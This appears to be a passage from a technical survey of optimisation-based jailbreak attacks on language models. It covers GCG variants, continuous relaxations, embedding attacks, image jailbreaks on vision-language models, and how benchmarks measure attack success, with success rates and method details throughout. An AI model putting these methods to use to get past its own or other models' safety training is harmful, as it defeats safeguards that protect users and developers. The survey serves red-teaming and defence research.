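The most thorough repair drops the idea of a correct opening and has a judge model score complete answers. Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attacker wants an input $x$ that maximises the expected score over everything the model might write:

$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

If the judge is well calibrated, $J(x)$ is simply the probability of a harmful answer. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient can be written as an average over answers sampled from the model:

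$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. Reinforcement learning usually uses it to adjust a model's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors of the input. As in GCG, the attacker only has to differentiate through a log probability, in this case that of each sampled answer, so the judge doesn't need to be differentiable.

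A handful of samples gives a very noisy estimate. Subtracting a baseline from each score reduces the noise, and it introduces no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sample in question, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)] = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$. The attack uses the average score of the other samples:

$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

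Suppose the model gives four answers and the judge scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The compliant answer gets a weight of $1 - 0 = 1$, and each refusal gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The search then makes the compliant answer more likely and the three refusals less likely, without needing a predefined list of refusal phrases. GCG's loss is the special case where the only "sample" is always the affirmative target, with a score of 1.

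When all the samples are refusals, as they usually are at the start, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. To address this, the attack shifts the baseline slightly so that it still pushes away from refusals. It also chooses its samples, using up to four: the old affirmative target, one random answer, the model's single most predictable answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. Because these don't fairly represent the model's distribution, the estimate is biased, but it needs fewer samples.

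The choice of samples strongly affects the success rate. On Llama 3 8B, plain GCG succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding the random answer and extending the affirmative target to a comparable length left the rate at 34%. Adding the most likely harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the most predictable answer raised it to 73%. In one run, a random answer was first harmful at step 7, and the most predictable answer was first harmful at step 17. After that, the original affirmative target became less likely again because the search had found a better target.

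On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with its own judge model, the reward improved GCG on all five models tested:

| Model | Affirmative target (%) | Judge's reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 |

The same judge supplied the reward and determined which attacks had succeeded, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit this judge's mistakes. That is probably not the main explanation, because adding the reward to an attack that relaxes tokens into continuous mixtures also raised success on all five models, and that test used different judges for the search and the final evaluation. On Llama 2, though, success rose only from 17% to 22%.

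Using the reward makes each step take more computation. GCG scores each of its 512 candidates against one short target, whereas the reward-based attack scores each candidate against up to three answers, usually of 40 tokens or more. At every step it also generates new answers of up to 128 tokens for the judge to grade. The judge takes up memory too. In these experiments it had 13 billion parameters, more than any of the models under attack. Even so, at equal running time the attack beat plain GCG on Llama 3 8B over most of the range tested.

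### Getting more from each step

GCG runs the model on hundreds of candidates and adopts one, even if a dozen others would also have lowered the loss. I-GCG tries to combine them. It ranks the single-swap candidates by exact loss and merges the best two, then the best three, and so on up to the best seven. Swaps that help separately may not help together, so I-GCG computes the exact loss of each merged suffix before adopting the best. These few extra evaluations lengthened a step from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds. As the table above shows, success rose from 54% to 72% and the average number of steps fell by about a fifth.

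Momentum is meant to reduce the effect of noise in the gradient. GCG builds its shortlist from the gradient at the current suffix alone, and that gradient can change considerably after a single swap. MAC, a 2024 attack by Yihao Zhang and Zeming Wei, also uses the gradients from earlier steps, so the shortlist depends less on any one gradient. In Jia and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2, MAC succeeded on 28 of 50 requests (56%) and GCG on 27 (54%).

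Probe sampling, which Zhao and colleagues introduced the same year, aims to reduce the computation that the exact test requires. A small draft model scores the candidates first, and the large model checks only the most promising. The software runs both models on a few of the candidates and compares their rankings to decide how far to rely on the draft model. The more closely the rankings agree, the fewer candidates the large model checks. Probe sampling also scored 56% in the same comparison, which suggests that the screening doesn't discard many useful swaps. Success rates alone are not enough to evaluate the method, since its purpose is speed.

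TAO-Attack changes how the shortlist is made, because GCG's dot-product score can rank a distant token first even when the step to it is far from the downhill direction. Take the toy loss $(e_1 - 1)^2 + (e_2 - 0.5)^2$ again, with the current token at (0, 0) and a loss of 1.25. GCG predicts a fall of 5 for a token at (0, 5) and a fall of 2 for one at (1, 0), but the distant token actually raises the loss to 21.25 and the near one lowers it to 0.25. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose steps make the smallest angle with the downhill direction, then favours longer steps among them. The angle is 27 degrees for the near token and 63 for the distant one, so the near one ranks first. A token that overshoots, like the one at (2, 2) in the earlier example, can still pass this filter, so the attack keeps the exact test.

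TAO-Attack draws its candidates at random in proportion to their scores, so a control experiment gave GCG the same kind of random draw. Success stayed at 55%, whereas scoring by direction raised it to 65%. This gain is modest, and far smaller than the gain from the new loss.

### Starting points and token positions

GCG normally starts from a row of exclamation marks. In I-GCG's tests, starting from a suffix that had already worked on another request cut the average number of steps from 510 to 180. Jia and colleagues picked an easy request by hand, optimised a suffix for it, and started all the other searches from that suffix.

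LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, automated the choice of starting suffix. They group similar requests in advance and optimise one suffix for each group. For a new request, the software computes the loss with each of these suffixes, which takes only a few forward passes, and starts the search from the one with the lowest loss. On Llama-2, the starting loss predicted the length of the search well, with a median rank correlation of 0.74. They explain the benefit by noting that attacks on different requests shift the model's internal activations in similar directions, so a suffix optimised for earlier requests already produces part of the shift needed for a new one.

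These warm starts make attacks harder to compare. I-GCG and TAO-Attack both reach a 100% success rate on Llama-2 when they start from a transferred suffix. From a fixed, uninformative start, I-GCG reached 68% and TAO-Attack 92% in the TAO-Attack paper's experiments.

The algorithm does not require the optimised tokens to come after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (*Beyond Suffixes*, 2026) ran the same search on 100 AdvBench requests with the tokens in front. They then moved each finished string to the other end of the request and counted a success if either placement worked. The figures are success rates in per cent.

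| Model | Optimised in front | Tried in both places | Optimised at end | Tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Neither position is better in general. Attack strings work much better at the end of the prompt on Mistral and at the front on Qwen, with no obvious way to predict which will work better. The gains from trying both positions are harder to interpret, because the attacker also gets a second attempt. A fair control would give two attempts to strings in a fixed position. Still, a tester who used only suffixes could have estimated Qwen's vulnerability at 45% when the same algorithm reaches 60%.

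### Many short runs

A greedy search can settle on an unpromising suffix early and spend the rest of its budget improving it. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divide the usual 500 steps among several runs instead of spending them all on one. They start with ten independent runs of 30 steps each, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each.

The method also changes how it selects suffixes. When one suffix has to work on many requests, its average loss can keep falling because the loss falls further on requests where it already succeeds. The new rule first keeps only suffixes that have a low loss on nearly as many requests as the best one in the pool. It then ranks these partly by their average loss on the harder half of the requests.

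A universal suffix optimised on 20 HarmBench requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 43.7% of 200 test requests with ordinary GCG and on 78.7% with the new method. The rate was 55.0% when the researchers used the new rule only to choose which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. So a large part of the gain comes from better selection, not just from having more runs. In a separate test with a fixed budget of 500 steps, attacks on other models worked better with several starts than with one, and about ten was often best.

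The finding agrees with earlier evidence that restarts help, but there are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Every prompt in these tests also told the model how to begin its reply, so the rates are not comparable with those of plain GCG elsewhere. The researchers report that search time fell from 471 minutes to 195, but they don't explain how the same number of steps could take less than half as long. The standard deviations in another table, for a different model, are labelled as placeholders in its caption.

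### Attacks that read like ordinary text

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, which makes them easy to spot for human readers and for filters that measure perplexity. One remedy is to put fluency into the loss, as *Kov* (2024) does:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) + \lambda\,F(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the average negative log probability of the input's own tokens, each given the tokens before it, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$, this is GCG. With a larger $\lambda$, the search may reject a swap that makes the target more likely if it also makes the text less fluent, so the attacker gains fluency but loses some control over the reply.

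AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a human-written jailbreak and evolves it with a genetic algorithm, keeping the variants that make the target most likely. Its prompts stay readable, partly because they start from readable text. Jia and colleagues measured success rates of 100% on Vicuna and 96% on Mistral, but 26% on Llama-2, about half of GCG's rate on that model. COLD-Attack (Guo and colleagues, 2024) optimises a continuous mixture of tokens for both fluency and the target, then converts the result into words. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), Turbal, Metevier and colleagues argue that this conversion loses much of the precision gained in optimisation, so such methods struggle to make the model begin its response with particular words.

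Their own attack takes its proposals from a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The prompt begins as 80 blanks. At each step the software picks 20 positions at random, uses the diffusion model to find the 32 most likely tokens for each, and draws 64 candidates from these 640. The diffusion model provisionally fills any remaining blanks, since the target model can't process a text with gaps. The target model then scores the completed candidates, and the search keeps the best swap. The method is GCG with a different source of suggestions. It requires no gradients, but it needs the probability of a chosen target, which only some services reveal.

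On 48 requests, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 71% against Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN never succeeded against either. GCG also scored 0% on the smaller model when it was compressed to four bits per weight, but reached 25% on the uncompressed model. The remaining gap isn't all due to the diffusion model, because the new attack also includes steps that GCG didn't get. After forcing the target opening, it continues to search, has a judge model grade full replies, and submits the best prompt from a pool of at least eight.

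### Generators trained on successful suffixes

An attacker with many requests can avoid repeating the search by training a model to write suffixes. In 2024, Zeyi Liao and Huan Sun trained AmpleGCG on successful GCG suffixes to generate new ones for a given request. Generating a suffix takes seconds, but a single generated suffix is less reliable than one optimised for that request. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, AmpleGCG succeeded on 28% of requests against Llama-2, compared with 54% for GCG.

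*SALSA* (2026) introduces a much smaller generator, trained on only 1,686 GCG suffixes. It turns random numbers into suffixes that resemble its training examples, without using the request as input. It generates a hundred suffixes in 0.04 seconds, while one GCG search takes about six minutes. The attacker tries all hundred on the request, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. By this measure, it succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-13B, although the training suffixes came from other models.

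With a single suffix per request, the success rate was 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 54% of the time, 25 about 72%, and 100 more than 99%. The measured rates were 48%, 73% and 96%. The generator's strength is therefore that it makes weak suffixes quickly enough for an attacker to try many, and one of them nearly always works. The quoted times exclude the time needed for the target model to write a hundred replies and for someone to check them. A service that limits or monitors repeated attempts would make this attack much harder.

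*SALSA* also argues mathematically that generated suffixes should work. The average success of the generator's suffixes differs from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two probability distributions differ. This bound is correct but of little use here. The training distribution consists of 1,686 strings, so a generator that writes only new suffixes is at distance 1 from it, and the bound then allows any success rate. The support for the claim therefore has to come from the experiments, which do show that working suffixes have patterns a small model can learn.

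### Random search and the value of the gradient

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed in 2024 that an attacker does not need gradients. Their random search changes some tokens, checks whether the first word of the target has become more likely, and keeps the change if it has. Jia and colleagues compared it with I-GCG on Llama-2. Both methods succeeded on every request when they started from a suffix that had worked on another request. Without this starting point, random search succeeded on 50% of requests and I-GCG on 82%.

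I-GCG also used a longer target and merged swaps, so the 32-point gap does not measure the effect of the gradient alone. In the same paper, plain GCG reached 54%, succeeding on only two more requests than random search. GCG and random search also differ in other ways, such as how they word the prompt, but the result gives little reason to think that gradients make the difference on this model.

In a cleaner test on Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE researchers separately varied how the attack proposed swaps (at random, with the gradient of the affirmative loss, or with the gradient of the reward) and how it chose among them (by affirmative loss or by reward). Random proposals did worst with either selection method, so the gradient does carry useful information. But random proposals chosen by reward beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. The affirmative gradient also worked well when candidates were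 chosen by reward, perhaps because a batch of 512 varied candidates usually contains a good one whichever gradient is used to propose them.

This conflicts somewhat with the prompt-injection experiment by Hofer and colleagues, in which random proposals did slightly better than gradient-guided ones on Qwen3-4B. How much the gradient helps probably depends on the model and the task. Still, both experiments suggest that an attacker gives up fairly little by working without the gradient, and that choosing candidates by a better objective can more than make up for the loss.

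A tester with a fixed budget should therefore improve the loss, the starting suffix and the number of restarts before trying to refine the gradient. Keeping the weights secret also gives less protection than the phrase "gradient-based attack" implies, because random search and the diffusion-guided attack both work through an interface that reveals the probability of the words the attacker wants. To block them, a provider must withhold those probabilities too.

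## Attacks that treat the input as continuous

GCG and its successors always work with a suffix made of real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest swaps. Another family of attacks lets each position hold a blend of several tokens. The attacker adjusts the blend by ordinary gradient descent, as one would adjust the pixels of an image, and looks for real tokens along the way or at the end. Each step of this continuous relaxation takes little compute, because one backward pass gives an update for every position and the attacker has no batch of candidates to test, but turning the blends back into text is difficult.

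### How a good mixture becomes a bad token

In a relaxed suffix, each position has a list of weights, one per vocabulary token. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so an ordinary one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the weight. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings:

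$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j\, e(j)$$

The layers after the embedding layer accept any vector of the right length, so the loss and its gradient are well defined even when the vector is not the embedding of any token.

The toy loss used to explain GCG, $(e_1 - 1)^2 + (e_2 - 0.5)^2$, shows how rounding a mixture of tokens to a single token can raise the loss. Take token C at (0, 1.5) and a new token E at (2.5, −1). A mixture of 60% C and 40% E lies at (1, 0.5), where the loss and its gradient are both zero, so descent stops. Keeping only the heavier token gives C, whose loss is 2.00. That is higher than the 1.25 of token A, where the GCG example began, and the 0.25 of token B, which has no weight in the mixture. A real suffix has about twenty positions, and rounding each one also changes the context for the others.

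*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this problem the "projection gap". The attacks below differ mainly in how they try to close it.

### Sampling tokens: GBDA

Guo and colleagues' own attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It keeps an adjustable score $\Theta_{i,j}$ for token $j$ at position $i$ and draws random weights from those scores:

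$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, each draw approaches a single real token, chosen with the probability set by the scores. At higher temperatures the draw is a smooth mixture of tokens, so the attacker can differentiate through it.

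Suppose two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, while at $T = 0.1$ the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. The draw at the lower temperature is almost real text, but a small change in the scores moves the weights about 400 times less, so the gradient is much smaller.

Even at a low temperature, the underlying distribution can stay spread out. If two tokens have equal scores, each will appear in about half the draws, and perhaps only one of them works. Guo and colleagues therefore draw several texts at the end and test each. This was good enough against classifiers. On a news-topic test, GBDA cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

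GBDA did badly against refusals in the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, possibly in part because it was poorly tuned. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) tried well over a hundred configurations and got GBDA to a 40% success rate on Vicuna within 60 seconds per request. GCG reached 83% in the same time.

### Rounding at every step: PEZ

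Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, wanted readable prompts for image generators and classifiers, not jailbreaks. Their algorithm, PEZ, stores a continuous embedding $P$ for each position. At every step it rounds $P$ to the nearest real token embedding $P'$, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded copy:

$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$$

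The unrounded copy lets small steps accumulate. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the embedding rises. The copy starts at 0.3, which rounds to 0, and each step adds 0.1. After three steps the copy is at 0.6, which rounds to 1, so the token changes. An algorithm that stored only the rounded value would return to 0 after every step, unless the step size were large enough to reach a value that rounds to 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values.

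PEZ worked well for its original purpose. Its eight-token prompts made an image generator reproduce the content of photographs almost as well as a specialised tool that used up to 77 tokens and a large bank of keywords. It failed against aligned models. When Zou and colleagues tried to force exact harmful strings, PEZ's average loss was 2.3 on Vicuna and 4.5 on Llama-2, compared with 0.1 and 0.3 for GCG. A likely cause is that PEZ follows the gradient at real tokens without comparing alternatives, and that gradient poorly predicts the effect of changing a whole token. The projection gap cannot explain the failure, because PEZ does evaluate real tokens.

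### Controlling the mixture: projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues returned to mixtures but kept them close to real tokens throughout. Their attack applies projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for attacking image classifiers, to the mixture weights. After each gradient step, the weights may be negative or not add up to one, so the attack makes two corrections.

The first projection finds the nearest valid set of weights by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting any negative results to zero. For example, if a step produces (0.8, 0.5, −0.1), subtracting 0.15 gives (0.65, 0.35, 0). This removes weak tokens, whereas a softmax formula like GBDA's always leaves them some weight.

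The second correction limits how mixed the weights are, using the Gini index

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

which is zero for a single token and grows as the weight spreads out. For (0.65, 0.35, 0) it is 0.455. If the limit is 0.3, the correction pushes the two weights apart until they are roughly 0.82 and 0.18. On one example request, the two corrections together cut the possibilities from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten.

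At every step, the attack also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting discrete suffix, and keeps the best suffix found so far. The later implementation in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also decodes this suffix to text and retokenizes it, as is usual, before scoring it.

On Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues report 87% success for PGD within 60 seconds per request, slightly above GCG's 83%. PGD made 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, because each GCG step tests hundreds of candidates. By their measurements, PGD reached the same results with up to ten times less computation. PGD's times are averages over 25 requests attacked in parallel, so an attacker with a single request would gain less speed.

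The control on mixing contributed little. A second refinement let the suffix change length. The average loss was 0.092 with neither refinement, 0.085 with adjustable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the drop from 0.085 to 0.078 could be noise. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to working on the weights directly.

The original PGD experiments covered only Vicuna and two versions of Falcon 7B, and Vicuna was already easy to attack. PGD also did poorly against Llama 2 in the *REINFORCE* experiments. Its matching GCG on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that relaxation could work against a more resistant model.

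### Gradual sparsification: ADC

The stronger evidence came later in 2024, from Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. Their attack, ADC, starts with weights spread over the whole vocabulary and allows fewer tokens per position as the search improves. The number allowed is

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model currently predicts wrongly})$$

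With ten tokens wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. With three wrong it is about 20, and with none wrong it is 1, so every position must hold a single real token. When $S$ is not a whole number, the software varies the limit between positions. For example, with one token wrong, $S$ is 2.7, so 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two.

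The schedule depends on progress rather than on the number of steps, so the search can mix tokens freely until it finds a good mixture. On Llama-2, fixed limits of one, two and three tokens per position had success rates of 29.0%, 62.3% and zero, compared with 96.2% for the adaptive schedule.

Two other choices help ADC's search leave bad regions. ADC avoids softmax because it makes the gradient for a token's score proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight has dropped to nearly zero can hardly recover. ADC also uses very high momentum, which carries the direction of past gradients into each new step. Without momentum, success on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

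Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests and on 574 exact strings. The variant ADC+ uses half as many starts as ADC and, if none succeeds, runs GCG on the best suffix for 100 steps.

| Model | Method | Requests (%) | Exact strings (%) | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 53.8 | 41.3 | 20.6 |
| | ADC | 96.2 | 32.6 | 11.1 |
| | ADC+ | 96.5 | 75.4 | 8.2 |
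| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99.4 | 90.6 | 3.0 |
| | ADC | 99.8 | 99.0 | 2.3 |
| | ADC+ | 99.8 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | GCG | 98.1 | 52.4 | 13.2 |
| | ADC | 99.8 | 92.9 | 7.9 |
| | ADC+ | 98.8 | 98.4 | 6.1 |

Without early stopping, ADC needs 93% of GCG's computation and ADC+ needs 67%. ADC divides its computation among 16 random starts, while GCG uses only one. Given how much restarts help GCG, some of the gap on Llama-2 probably comes from them rather than from replacing token search with a continuous relaxation.

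On exact strings, ADC alone did worse than GCG against Llama-2, but adding a short GCG run more than doubled its success rate. Hu and colleagues attribute ADC's weakness here to their large, fixed step size, which slows progress once the loss is low. Gradient descent on token mixtures seems to get close to a solution quickly, but testing real tokens one swap at a time works better for the last improvements.

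ADC also succeeded on 26.5% of HarmBench requests against a version of Zephyr trained to resist token attacks, while GCG scored zero. Later work, including attack methods found by AI agents, builds on ADC.

### Attacks that never return to text

An attacker who controls the embeddings directly can skip the conversion. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few free vectors $e_{adv}$ to the embedded request and update them all at once:

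$$e_{adv} \leftarrow e_{adv} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so every coordinate moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The vectors may end up any distance from the nearest token's embedding.

With continuous inputs, the models gave the target response after nine steps on average, about a ten-thousandth of the work of a token search. A single free vector produced answers classed as harmful for 99.4% to 100% of requests on every model tested, though this counts a request as broken if any attempt during the optimisation worked. When only the first attempt that produced the target was counted, the success rate on Llama-2 fell to as little as 68.5%. The judge looked for stock refusal phrases and did not check whether the answers were correct.

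Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a single set of vectors on 130 requests and compared this attack with fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Fine-tuning reached 88.8% success on the remaining requests after 50 iterations. The vectors reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory.

Embedding attacks don't work through a text interface, because the service looks up the embeddings itself and no text produces the optimised vectors. The vectors don't transfer to other models either, as Wen and colleagues point out, because models differ in the length and meaning of their embeddings. Anyone who can insert the vectors already runs the model and could change its weights instead. Embedding attacks are therefore a way to test open models, and they need little enough compute to run during training that teaches a model to resist attack.

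*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) tests its defence with PEZ and with an embedding attack, which it uses as an upper bound on what token attacks could achieve. Every real suffix is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best embedding attack must do at least as well as the best suffix of the same length. But the bound can be very loose. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information, whereas an embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. A model may therefore fail this test and still resist anything a user can type. Passing shows only that the model resisted one particular optimiser, which may have missed a better attack.

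Schwinn and colleagues suggest also using embedding attacks to test whether a model has lost knowledge that its developers tried to remove. They asked a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter 55 questions about the books. It answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Embedding attacks recovered up to 30.9%, using target responses that did not contain the answers. However, that figure counts a question as answered if any of many attempts was right. Sampling 100 varied answers per question, with no attack, recovered 27.8%, so most of the apparent recovery needed only repeated attempts.

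### Images as a continuous input

Many services accept pictures as well as text, so an outsider can supply a nearly continuous input instead of discrete tokens. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small connector network maps them into the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes them alongside the embedded text. All of these steps are differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to the pixels.

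Rounding hardly affects attacks on images, because each colour value has 256 levels and saving the optimised picture as an ordinary file shifts a value by at most a five-hundredth of its range. This explains why Carlini and colleagues could break every image-reading model they attacked in 2023, while their text attacks mostly failed.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models. Each image was optimised on many requests at once. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised for, usually within 500 gradient steps, and also worked on requests outside the optimisation set. Safety training of the underlying language model did not noticeably change the number of steps needed.

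To work against a closed service, an image would have to transfer from the models it was optimised on. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. This contrasts with earlier attacks, since adversarial images often transfer between classifiers and some GCG suffixes had transferred between chatbots. Optimising an image on eight models together jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as optimising on one, but the image had no effect on a ninth model.

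Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point at which transfer begins. A judge model scored how harmful and useful the answers were, giving about 87.5% on the attacked model. For three sister models with the same starting weights and additional training data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image made for one model also lost its effect as that model's training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score had dropped to about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack. Combining eight near-copies of a target gave almost the full effect on it, except that a model whose connector had been through a separate first stage of training still resisted. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

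One possible reason is that models take the same inputs but represent them differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes to an image's pixels often fooled other classifiers, but changes made directly to one classifier's activations rarely did. The language model inside a vision-language model receives an image as internal vectors whose form is specific to that model's connector. An image optimised to produce the right vectors in one model may therefore produce meaningless ones in another. This would explain why the images failed to transfer even between models with the same components.

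Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, improved transfer by making the image less specific to its surrogate. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and scales the image during optimisation and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Its loss averages the embeddings of the model's predicted next tokens, weighted by probability, and rewards closeness in meaning to the target instead of an exact match. Without the restrictions on the image, the attack still succeeded on most requests to the surrogate but did much worse on average on other models. When the restrictions were applied, the image contained shapes resembling letters, which different models may well interpret alike.

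The surrogate was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The first two rows are averages over five other open models, and all figures are success rates in per cent.

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, AdvBench | 6.0 | 52.2 |
| Open models, SafeBench | 40.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
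| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The image doesn't account for all of UltraBreak's gains on open models, because the attack also adds instructions to the text of the request. On AdvBench, that text alone succeeded about a quarter of the time across four of the open models, almost entirely because LLaVA, a weakly aligned model, complied with 91% of requests. The image mattered much more on Qwen2.5-VL, where it raised success from 0.4% to 35.8%.

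UltraBreak had no clear gain on the two strongest commercial models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it did worse than asking directly. On GPT-5 its advantage may be a single request, because the rates for both models are all even numbers, which would fit a test of 50 requests. The rates without an attack are high enough that someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the images worked.

Cui and colleagues blame the size of the surrogate, which they describe as at least an order of magnitude smaller than these targets. In their tests on the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. But their surrogates had only two and seven billion parameters, and commercial models also differ in safety training and filtering, so these results don't show whether a larger surrogate would be enough.

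## How to measure and compare attacks

Published success rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks described so far, because nearly every team measured them differently. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine distinct set-ups in the early literature on automated jailbreaks. They write the attack success rate for one unwanted behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

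The attack $g$ supplies $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the model $f$ generates $T$ tokens in response to each, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate therefore depends on the requests, the judge, the number of tries and the length of the replies. It also depends on the compute used to find the inputs, which the formula omits.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the reply length can shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only looks for refusal phrases, probably because a short reply can end before the model refuses. They fixed the reply length $T$ at 512 tokens.

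The number of tries can matter even more. The formula averages over tries, while many papers count a request as broken if any try works. An attack that succeeds on three of ten tries scores 30% with averaging and 100% if any success counts. The success rate of the suffix generator SALSA was high because a request counted as broken if any one of a hundred suffixes worked.

### The requests

Many of the results so far come from AdvBench, a repetitive set of requests that Zou and colleagues compiled in 2023. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. *The AI Safety Illusion* compared the items with one another and found that over 70% exceed a similarity score of 0.9 and over 11% exceed 0.99. This repetition weakens any claim that a universal suffix works on "new" requests, since some test requests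 may be near-copies of those used to optimise the suffix.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and corrects two other faults. First, a search engine can answer many AdvBench requests. One of HarmBench's developers tried 20 of them on Google and found answers to half. HarmBench therefore includes 100 requests that come with a supporting text the reply has to use, and the same test on 20 of these found answers to none. Second, many people would make some of the requests for innocent reasons, so the developers removed or rewrote such items. They also reserved 410 behaviours for testing and allow attackers to tune only on the other 100.

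A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on either set. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request for a fake charity's business plan and a question about which businesses have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that blocks both probably reacts to the topic. JailbreakBench also archives the attack prompts and the replies, so anyone can judge them again later.

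Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT benchmark to have requests with checkable answers. It contains 313 requests that the major developers' models refused, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. An earlier set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms, so no reply can be right or wrong.

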